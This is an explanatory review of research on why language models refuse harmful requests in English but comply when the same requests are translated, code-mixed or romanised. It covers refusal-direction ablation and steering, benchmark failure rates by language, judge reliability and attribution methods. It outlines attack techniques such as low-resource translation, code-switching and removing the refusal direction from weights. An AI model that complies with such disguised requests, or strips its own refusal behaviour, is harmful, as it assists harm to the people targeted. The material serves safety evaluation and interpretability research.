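# Locating and correcting the internal causes of multilingual and code-mixed safety failures in language models

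## What a multilingual safety failure is and how its cause can be located

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm. A multilingual safety failure occurs when a model declines such a request in one language, usually English, but complies with it in another language or in a mixture of languages. For example, most chat models will decline to write a letter inciting violence against a group when asked in English. The same models will often write it when asked in Yoruba, a West African language with millions of speakers but little text on the web. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful requests in English and 82.9% of the same requests in Yoruba.

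Anyone who can read a model's replies can count its multilingual safety failures. To find their cause, researchers have to examine what the model computes between reading the prompt and producing the first word of its answer, which requires a model whose internal values they can inspect.

### Translated, mixed and respelled prompts

A mixed-language prompt contains two or more languages, unlike a full translation, which replaces every word of the request. Linguists often use "code-mixing" for mixture inside a sentence, as when a Hindi speaker uses English nouns in a Hindi clause, and "code-switching" for a change of language between sentences or speakers. AI papers do not keep to this usage. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, uses "code-switching" for prompts in which a program has translated part of an English request. Each harmful request has a harmless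 counterpart with the same structure; for example, a letter inciting violence is paired with a letter encouraging peace. The program finds the stretch where the two requests differ and translates only the words in it, leaving the rest in English. In the paper's Japanese example, the translated words keep their English order, which no bilingual speaker would write.

Transliteration changes the script but not the language, so Hindi written in Latin letters is still Hindi. In everyday messages from India, it often occurs together with code-mixing. Ifebi and colleagues also test "translationese", text translated from English into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again, so that it carries the marks of machine translation.

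These manipulations may cause failures for different reasons. The model may miss the meaning of a request entirely when the whole prompt is in Yoruba. If only the dangerous phrase is in Yoruba, the model can still use the surrounding English, so any loss of meaning must come from that phrase or from the mixing of languages. A model that processes a language well in its own script may still fail when the prompt is romanised. An explanation that holds for translated prompts therefore needs separate testing on mixed ones.

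### Telling a safety failure from a general breakdown

A model that understands little Yoruba might refuse requests at random or refuse all of them, so researchers measure both the share of harmful requests it refuses (harmful refusal) and the share of harmless requests it refuses (harmless refusal). Selectivity is harmful refusal minus harmless refusal, in percentage points. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) report that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, refuses 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones. Its selectivity is 3.7 points, so it barely distinguishes the two, though the harmful refusal rate alone would suggest partial protection.

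Many studies instead report an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on the scoring rule. Ifebi and colleagues discard incoherent text, then count every remaining reply that an automatic judge does not label a refusal. This kind of rule counts a confused but harmless answer as a successful attack. A stricter rule counts only replies that contain harmful content.

### What happens inside the model

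A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The Llama-2 models that several early studies used have between 32 and 80. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes an update and adds it, so the vector at each token position accumulates what every earlier layer has written there. This running total is the residual stream. If $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, the layer does two things in turn:

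$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}=\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)}=\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}+\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn is attention, the only step that moves information between positions. It draws on the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions, using several parallel units called heads. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and its units are called neurons. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP with many, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

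With a chat model, the software places the user's request inside a template that marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The tokens after the request, known as post-instruction tokens, are identical for every request, so any variation in the model's state at those positions comes from the request through attention. Many studies read the model's state there. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions, gives the usual reasons: the vectors at these positions hold less of the request's particular content, and the model is about to compute its first output token.

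Language models learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on example replies or on preferences between replies, until it responds to harmful requests with an apology or a statement that it cannot help. These openings are so regular that Wang and colleagues score refusal from the first output token alone, comparing the total probability of typical refusal openers in each language with that of all other tokens. They describe the usual safety training as centred on English. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the learned response will extend to languages missing from the training examples.

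### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The basic tool in this field is a subtraction. Take a set of harmful prompts $D_H$ and a set of harmless ones $D_N$, record the residual stream at one layer and one position for each prompt, and average each set. The difference in means is

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_H|}\sum_{t\in D_H}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_N|}\sum_{t\in D_N}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

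Features that both sets share, such as grammar and politeness, mostly cancel, and the remainder points from the average harmless prompt towards the average harmful one. Dividing by its length gives a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The projection $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is then a score for how far any prompt lies along that line. To remove the direction, one subtracts the projection:

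$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

To strengthen it, one adds a multiple, with $\alpha$ setting the dose:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

In a two-dimensional example with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, the score is 3. Removal gives $(0,4)$, and addition with $\alpha=2$ gives $(5,4)$. Neither operation changes the second coordinate, which stands for everything else the model has computed.

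Both operations act while the model runs, without changing its weights, so researchers call them steering. Removal can also be made permanent by applying the same projection to the weight matrices that write into the residual stream. This prevents the model from ever writing along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and has the same effect on behaviour.

### What English-language research had established

Much of the multilingual work builds on a result by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions. This gave a candidate vector for each combination of layer and post-instruction token position. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, with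 the least disturbance to other behaviour. Removing this direction at all layers and positions cut refusals on 100 harmful test requests and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests; one Gemma model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous.

The control was incomplete in some settings. On another test set, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default one. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed between the two conditions.

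The experiment also left unclear whether a vector computed from its training data represented harmfulness, the coming refusal, or a blend of both, because the models refused almost all of the harmful requests in that data and few of the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests lie near those for refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole template, they lie near those for accepted harmless requests, so prompts are grouped by harmfulness at the earlier position and by the coming reply at the later one. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

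Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so refusal rates alone cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a given request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act at a shallow level, by eliciting words that express refusal. The experiment is thus good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision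 to decline.

Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, find instead that effective jailbreaks noticeably lower the harmfulness signal. Harmfulness is also hard to measure reliably at the earlier position. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares separately trained models, the identity of the request's last token explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Translation usually changes that token, since languages differ in word order and punctuation, so comparisons across languages at this position need to control for it. *HARC* (2026) is a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, based on the view that their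 separation is a weakness.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has turned out to be too simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets of perpendicular vectors where any positive combination controls refusal. They also showed that removing one direction can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers, because the layers in between are not linear. When they required that removing one direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, they still found several directions. In one small Gemma model, removing four of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the direction found by averaging.

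Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to requests too vague to answer. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. A single vector can therefore control refusal even when the underlying mechanism has several parts.

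In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated what language a multilingual model uses internally. They studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model was given a French word to translate into Chinese, its middle layers favoured the English word, and only the last layers favoured the Chinese one. The researchers proposed that the model uses a space of concepts that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages, but they did not conclude that it translates into English.

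Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, have since shown that the answer depends on the measurement method. The logit lens detects more English than a method that compares hidden states with the typical states for each language, and the English bias is weaker in models with more multilingual ability. The Yoruba figures show that refusal learned in English does not reliably carry over to other languages, although the idea appeals for safety because refusal might attach to shared concepts and so transfer.

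### One name for different objects

The studies that applied these tools to other languages kept the terms but changed the method. Besides the three already introduced, the main one is *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), which examines Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages.

| Study | Name used | What the averages contrast | Where the researchers read it |
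|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | refusal direction | harmful and harmless prompts | a post-instruction token, chosen by effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | harmfulness direction | harmful and harmless prompts | last token of the request |
| Zhao and colleagues | refusal direction | refused and accepted prompts | last token of the whole prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | refusal direction | harmful and harmless prompts | a post-instruction token, chosen by effect |
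| Aziz and colleagues | harmfulness direction | harmful and harmless prompts | final token |
| Ifebi and colleagues | refusal direction | refused and answered prompts, in English | last post-instruction token |
| Kompella and Mahajan | harm axis | harmful and harmless prompts | the input |
| Kompella and Mahajan | refusal direction | refused and answered prompts | the point where the model gives its verdict |

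Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues thus work with nearly the same object under opposite names. How much the two contrasts differ also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues drop harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so their harmful set consists mostly of prompts it would refuse, and their direction can reflect either harmfulness or refusal, regardless of its name. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, cites Arditi and colleagues as the basis for its method but contrasts refused with non-refused prompts, and reads two models at different positions.

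Distinguishing harmfulness directions from refusal directions resolves some apparent contradictions. Wang and colleagues find that refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, while Kompella and Mahajan find that the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Both can be true, because the first result compares one kind of vector across languages and the second compares two kinds of vector within one model. From here on, "harmfulness direction" means the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, whatever a paper calls it, and "refusal direction" means the contrast between refusing and complying.

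### Association, causal effect and origin

Methods for looking inside a model differ in how much they can prove. Attribution estimates how much each input word or internal component contributed to an output, often by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes in response to small changes in that activation. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain particular information. Both methods find only associations. For example, a probe that separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts shows that the information is present at the layer it was trained on, but the model may not use it.

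AUC, the usual score for a probe, can be high in a language even when the model fails to refuse any harmful prompts in it. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose that harmful prompts in English score 5 and 6, harmless ones score 1 and 2, and the model refuses anything above 4. If every score is 3 lower in Yoruba, the AUC is still a perfect 1, but the model refuses nothing.

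Researchers can test what causes a behaviour by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. Ablation removes a direction, neuron or head, and if the model then refuses less often, its refusals depended at least partly on what was removed. Adding a direction tests whether strengthening it is enough to produce refusal. Activation patching, as *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes it, overwrites activations during a run on one prompt with activations saved from a run on another. For example, a researcher can copy a vector from a prompt's English run into its Yoruba run, one layer at a time, and see where refusal returns.

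Such tests need controls, since a large enough disturbance changes any model's output. The standard control is a random vector of the same size. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan turned 65% of harmful answers into refusals by adding the harm axis at each step of the reply, while adding a random vector turned about 13% into refusals. Tests should also check harmless prompts and fluency, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish is not safer.

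The same study shows that an internal feature can be closely associated with refusal but have little effect on it. The study's refusal direction cleanly separates refused from answered cases, but adding it restored refusal in at most one case out of five. Editing the attention heads identified by attribution barely changed the refusal rate, although many replies in that test hit the length limit before reaching a verdict.

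Even a well-controlled causal effect does not show where a failure originated. Suppose that adding the harmfulness direction in a middle layer makes a model refuse harmful requests in Yoruba. The tokeniser may have split the Yoruba words into fragments that carry little meaning, the early layers may have extracted only part of the meaning, or they may have extracted all of it but safety training never connected it to refusal in Yoruba. The added vector would compensate in all three cases, so its effect does not distinguish between them. Layer-by-layer patching can narrow the possibilities, but showing that a gap in the training data caused the failure would require training models with and without the missing data.

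Aziz and colleagues distinguish two failures that look the same in the model's output but may need different fixes. A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and still comply. The first failure calls for teaching the model more about the language, while a small adjustment to signals already present in the model might be enough to correct the second.

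## How often models fail across languages, scripts and mixtures

Any explanation of multilingual safety failures must account for where they occur. Ifebi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they altered the same requests through full translation, code-switching, transliteration and translationese.

### One request altered in four ways

Their benchmark, Minionese, starts from 385 harmful English requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful phrases, and human reviewers checked that the two versions matched in structure and length. The researchers used Google Translate to cover 18 languages, which they sorted into tiers by the amount of training text available:

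| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (most text) | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
| 4 (least text) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

This gives 55,440 prompts in total. The researchers ran them on three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use. They counted a response to a harmful request as a failure if it was coherent and not a refusal.

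Under full translation, failures rose steeply as training text became scarcer. Llama failed on an average of about 8% of requests in Tier 1, but on 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. The Tier 4 averages were close to 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. The tiers predict failure rates less well for individual languages. Qwen failed more often in Swahili (96%), a Tier 3 language, than in Scottish Gaelic (90%) or Yoruba (75%). Aya, the safest of the three in Tier 4, failed 95% of the time in Swahili.

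Translationese, which adds a round trip through English, produced more failures than a single translation in languages in the middle of the range. Aya's failure rate in Korean rose from 14% to 51%, and Llama's in Hindi rose from 15% to 48%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the round trip makes the wording more natural and the harm harder for the model to detect. Repeated translation could also have softened some of the requests, and the paper does not measure how much of their meaning survived.

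Failure rates under code-switching varied less with resource level than those under translation. In Tier 4, Llama failed on 82% of requests in Yoruba, 85% in Zulu and 46% in Guaraní, while Aya failed on 62%, 62% and 42%. The paper ranks code-switching as the most effective alteration in Tier 4. That fits Aya's results, but full translation caused more failures for Llama in Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers suspect that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the input language, but have not tested this directly.

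*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025) tested ten models with prompts that combined up to ten languages. These prompts were more effective at eliciting undesirable replies than existing multilingual attacks. Like the word-by-word substitutions in Minionese, they do not resemble the way bilingual people write.

The effect of transliteration varied greatly by script. Llama failed on 97% of romanised requests in Chinese and 99% in both Korean and Hindi, and Aya failed on 98% in Korean and 84% in Arabic. Failure rates were near zero for several languages that already use the Latin alphabet, which is hard to explain. Romanising Yoruba, for example, should change little beyond its accent marks, yet Qwen's failure rate fell from 75% when requests were translated to 0% when they were transliterated. Either the accent marks matter a great deal or the two sets of prompts differed in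 some other way.

The high rates also need careful interpretation, because the romanised Chinese prompts have no tone marks and put a space after every syllable, which removes information a reader needs to tell words apart. In some replies, the models may therefore have been trying to answer a request they could not read. But unfamiliar spelling does not always lead to failure. The paper reports a failure rate of 0% for French, even though the program replaced most letters with Cyrillic ones, a spelling no French speaker uses.

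Ifebi and colleagues also report a sharp drop in safety between Tiers 2 and 3. They classified the models' behaviour as refusing, complying or mixed, and the share classed as refusing fell from 75% to 31% for Llama, from 88% to 50% for Qwen and from 75% to 31% for Aya. Each tier contains only a handful of languages, so one or two unusual ones can change these figures substantially. Aya was also classed as complying in 95% of Tier 4 cases, which is hard to reconcile with its average failure rate of about 35% on translated prompts in that tier. The evidence is therefore stronger for a decline across tiers than for a sudden threshold.

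### Translated prompts in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues tested two of the same models and Google's Gemma-2-9B, using only translated prompts. The table shows the percentage of 572 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
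| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

All three models complied far more often in Yoruba than in any other language, but resource level does not explain how the other languages rank. Llama complied much more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, which the researchers place among the mid- and low-resource languages. Compliance also varied by model. Gemma complied with less than 8% of requests in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with more than half.

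Poor translation could account for some of the Yoruba failures. Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and scored how closely they matched the originals in meaning, with 100 as a perfect match. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest of the languages they list. Some Yoruba prompts had probably lost part of their harmful meaning before the model read them. But the gap in translation quality between Thai and Yoruba looks too small to explain why Llama complied with 10% of requests in Thai and 83% in Yoruba.

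### Why the rates differ between studies

Three of the studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests in Yoruba. The failure rate is 74% in the table above, 75% in Minionese, and 56.5% when calculated from the refusal rate in Aziz and colleagues' study. Rates can differ even between studies with similar methods. Llama's average failure rate over the five Tier 1 languages is 4.4% in Wang and colleagues' data and about 8% in Ifebi and colleagues', although both teams translated the prompts with Google Translate and used the same judge for the replies. One team took its prompts from AdvBench alone, while the other used AdvBench and two further collections.

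Both teams judged replies with WildGuard, an open classifier that labels them as refusals or not. WildGuard is less reliable outside English, so both teams translated the replies into English first. Ifebi and colleagues warn that translation works worst for the lowest-resource languages, so the highest failure rates are also the least certain. They compared WildGuard's labels with human judgments on a random sample and found complete agreement, but they do not report the sample's size or languages.

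*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with human judges, part of a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya. Human annotators checked replies from two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. Their labels differed from those of an AI judge on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the AI judge often accepted as safe.

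A judge that looks only for refusals can instead overstate the failure rate. Vij and colleagues found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which would be impolite in those cultures. In Cantonese, the models sometimes declined implicitly by turning to legal alternatives. A rule that treats every non-refusal as a successful attack could count replies like these as failures even though they contain nothing harmful.

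The joint test also found a much smaller gap between languages. For both models, the share of replies that human annotators judged acceptable was within about 10 to 15% of the English result in every language, including Swahili, where Minionese found that Qwen and Aya failed on at least 95% of translated requests. The two results are not directly comparable, because the joint test used larger models, included some harmless prompts and scored replies on whether they were safe and relevant, not whether they were refusals. In Swahili, the joint test's two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories of harm.

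### Harmless pairs and confused replies

The code-switched prompts in Minionese show why a harmful request needs a matching harmless one. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the translated phrase. If a model cannot understand the Yoruba phrase that gives a letter's purpose, both prompts amount to the same English request to write a letter, and the model may write an ordinary letter for each. The judge then records a safety failure for the harmful prompt because the model did not refuse, although it produced nothing dangerous. Comparing the two replies would reveal the problem, since a model that had understood the phrase would write two different letters.

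Harmless prompts from an unrelated source are a weaker control because they also differ from the harmful ones in topic, length and phrasing. Ifebi and colleagues generated replies to all their harmless prompts but reported failure rates only for the harmful ones, so their results do not show how selectively the models refused.

Their coherence filter discards only replies that are in an unexpected language, contain invalid characters or run to fewer than 20 characters. Almost every reply passed, but the filter would also pass a fluent answer to the wrong question. Vij and colleagues describe a reply that is neither a refusal nor an answer. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, a model invented a film career for him, then switched to English and twice repeated a passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon. The annotators added a "not applicable" label during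 the exercise for such cases.

A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on how confused replies are scored. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs blog post about a volunteer research project, describes tests of Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts mixing English with Hindi or Romanian. The team's AI judge labelled about 30% of the replies as confused, meaning that the model had answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt or produced something incoherent. Refusals made up 66%. The failure rate is 4% if only harmful replies count as failures, and 34% if confused replies count too. The team does not assume that confused replies are safe. It expects that as models get better at reading mixed text, they will either refuse these prompts or give harmful answers, but it cannot predict which.

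### Romanised and mixed text from ordinary users

Many people mix languages or write in Latin letters without trying to get around a safeguard. Urdu speakers, for example, often type the language in Latin letters instead of Nastaliq, its usual Arabic-based script. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) examines how consistently models detect hate speech across these ways of writing, a task that matters for moderating what ordinary users post and read.

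Its results point in the opposite direction from those for romanised prompts in Minionese. In every model tested, labels were most stable on two datasets, one of romanised Urdu and one of romanised Urdu mixed with English. The study suggests that this is because romanised Urdu shares more words and tokens with English than Urdu in Nastaliq script does. Another reason may be that the models' training data probably included the romanised spellings people use online more often than machine-made ones. The study calls its finding suggestive because it had only one dataset for each condition, and the mixed one was labelled for emotion, not harm. A model could also label texts consistently and still fail to refuse harmful requests.

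### What developers report about leading models

All the failure rates above come from open models, most of them small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, covers harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's replies did not facilitate the requested harm. On the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused no harmless requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on the website.

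These figures pool all seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean similar rates in all of them, or about 37% in one and none in the rest. Anything close to the second case is unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages. But only one of the seven, Hindi, is in Tier 3 of Minionese, and none is in Tier 4, where the open models failed most often. Anthropic also does not mention mixed-language prompts in its account of these tests.

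### What replies cannot reveal

Better translations, human judges and matched harmless prompts would make all these rates more accurate, but they would not show whether a model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. A relevant and harmful answer to a request in Yoruba shows that the model understood the request, but the model may still have failed to detect that it was harmful.

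## Which words in a code-mixed prompt the model relies on

When a model complies with a harmful code-mixed request, researchers can estimate how much each word contributed to the reply. If the words that make the request harmful contribute much less than in the English version, the model may have stopped using them to recognise the harm. Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested this idea on prompts that mix English with ten other languages. They scored the words with integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a model's output among its inputs.

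### How integrated gradients scores a word

A gradient measures only the effect of a small change in an input, so on its own it can miss an input that matters a great deal. Suppose an output equals its input as the input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 without it.

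Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by collecting gradients along a path. A prompt enters the model as embeddings, the vectors that stand for its tokens before the first layer. The method starts from a baseline that represents the absence of input, which for text can be a vector of zeros. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real embeddings, computes the gradient at points along the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For coordinate $i$ of an input $x$ with baseline $x'$, the score is

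$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to be explained and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes. A token has many coordinates, so adding up their scores gives one number per token.

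The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. If a model gives a reply a probability of 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 after the real prompt, the token scores sum to 0.8. This property makes the method attractive, but the scores still depend on the researcher's choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of mathematical requirements lead to the same formula, and each fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The researcher also has to choose which output $F$ stands for, and that choice matters a lot for code-mixed prompts.

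### English mixed with ten languages

The ten languages were Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Banerjee and colleagues mixed each with English at a ratio of 60 to 40, using a model based on the grammar of code-mixing, in which one language provides the sentence structure and the other provides words within it. The mixed prompts should therefore be closer to bilingual writing than the substitutions in Minionese are. The test set had 814 general prompts and about 300 tied to particular cultures. Many of the published examples are questions that presuppose something hateful about a group, such as immigrants, rather than requests for help with a crime.

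The table shows the average percentage of prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | English | Code-mixed | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 9.19 | 67.58 | 58.39 |
| Llama | 27.84 | 49.08 | 21.24 |
| Mistral | 18.24 | 72.07 | 53.83 |

The rise from 9% to 69% reported in the paper's abstract is close to the result for Phi alone. Across the three models, the mean rises from about 18% to 63%. Banerjee and colleagues also found failures on real code-mixed text from social media, so the effect is not limited to machine-made mixtures.

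OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful. Native speakers checked a sample and disagreed with it on 16.7% of replies in Hindi mixtures and 20.0% in Bengali mixtures. Errors of that size could not explain the rises for Phi and Mistral, but they make Llama's smaller rise less certain.

Poor knowledge of the second language is unlikely to be the main cause. Mistral gave harmful replies to 76% of prompts that mixed English with Spanish, which has a great deal of training text, and to 64% of those that mixed English with Bengali. Models also seem to understand code-mixed text fairly well, although the evidence comes from factual questions rather than safety tests. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* tested nine open models on such questions in Indian languages. Accuracy was as much as 0.50 lower in the native language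 than in English, but on code-mixed versions it was within about 0.05 of English.

However, the comparison with English changes more than one thing. The researchers paired English questions with English answers and code-mixed questions with code-mixed answers, so the failures could come partly from having to write a mixed reply. The published Bengali and Hindi examples are also in Latin letters, so they combine code-mixing with transliteration.

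### From word scores to saliency drift

To compare a prompt with its mixed version, Banerjee and colleagues ranked the words in each by their scores, with rank 1 for the word that contributed most. They then took the inverse of each rank. Saliency drift is the change in this inverse rank:

$$\mathrm{drift}(w)=\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_{\text{English}}(w)}-\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_{\text{mixed}}(w)}$$

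A word that falls from rank 1 to rank 5 has a drift of $1-\tfrac{1}{5}=0.8$, while a word that falls the same four places from rank 5 to rank 9 has a drift of only $\tfrac{1}{5}-\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 0.09$. The measure therefore depends mostly on changes among the top two or three words. It can also rise just because a mixed prompt contains more words, since each additional word could outrank a harmful term.

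Among prompts that drew a safe reply in English but a harmful one when code-mixed, words that signal harm had much less influence in the mixed version. In a Hindi example, the influence score of a safety-critical word fell from 0.92 to 0.33. In a Bengali example, a prejudiced question about immigrants, three words that scored between 0.87 and 0.92 in English each lost roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The mixed prompt kept those three words in English and changed only the text around them, so translating them can't explain the drop.

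Drift was small when both versions of a prompt produced harmful replies and when both produced safe ones. Banerjee and colleagues treat the prompts with two safe replies as a control and conclude that the loss of attention to harmful words leads to the failures.

The same pattern would appear if the change in the reply caused the drift. Integrated gradients explains one output at a time. For the English prompt, the scores measure how much each word contributed to a refusal, and a word such as "destruction" naturally contributes a lot. For the mixed prompt, they measure how much each word contributed to a compliant answer, which may depend far more on the topic and wording of the question. The scores would then differ whenever a refusal turned into compliance, whatever caused the switch, and stay stable whenever both replies were of the same kind, as the three groups show.

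In the group with two harmful replies, the harmful words kept high scores and the model still complied, so a strong influence from those words does not guarantee a refusal. The control group is less informative than it could be. The paper's example from it is an innocent question about tourism in Japan, which contains no harmful words whose influence could fall. A better control would use harmful requests that the model refuses in both forms.

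Scoring the same output for both prompts could separate the explanations. The score could be, for example, how much more the model prefers a typical refusal opener to a compliant one. If harmful words still contributed less in the mixed version, the change would have to come from how the model processed the prompt.

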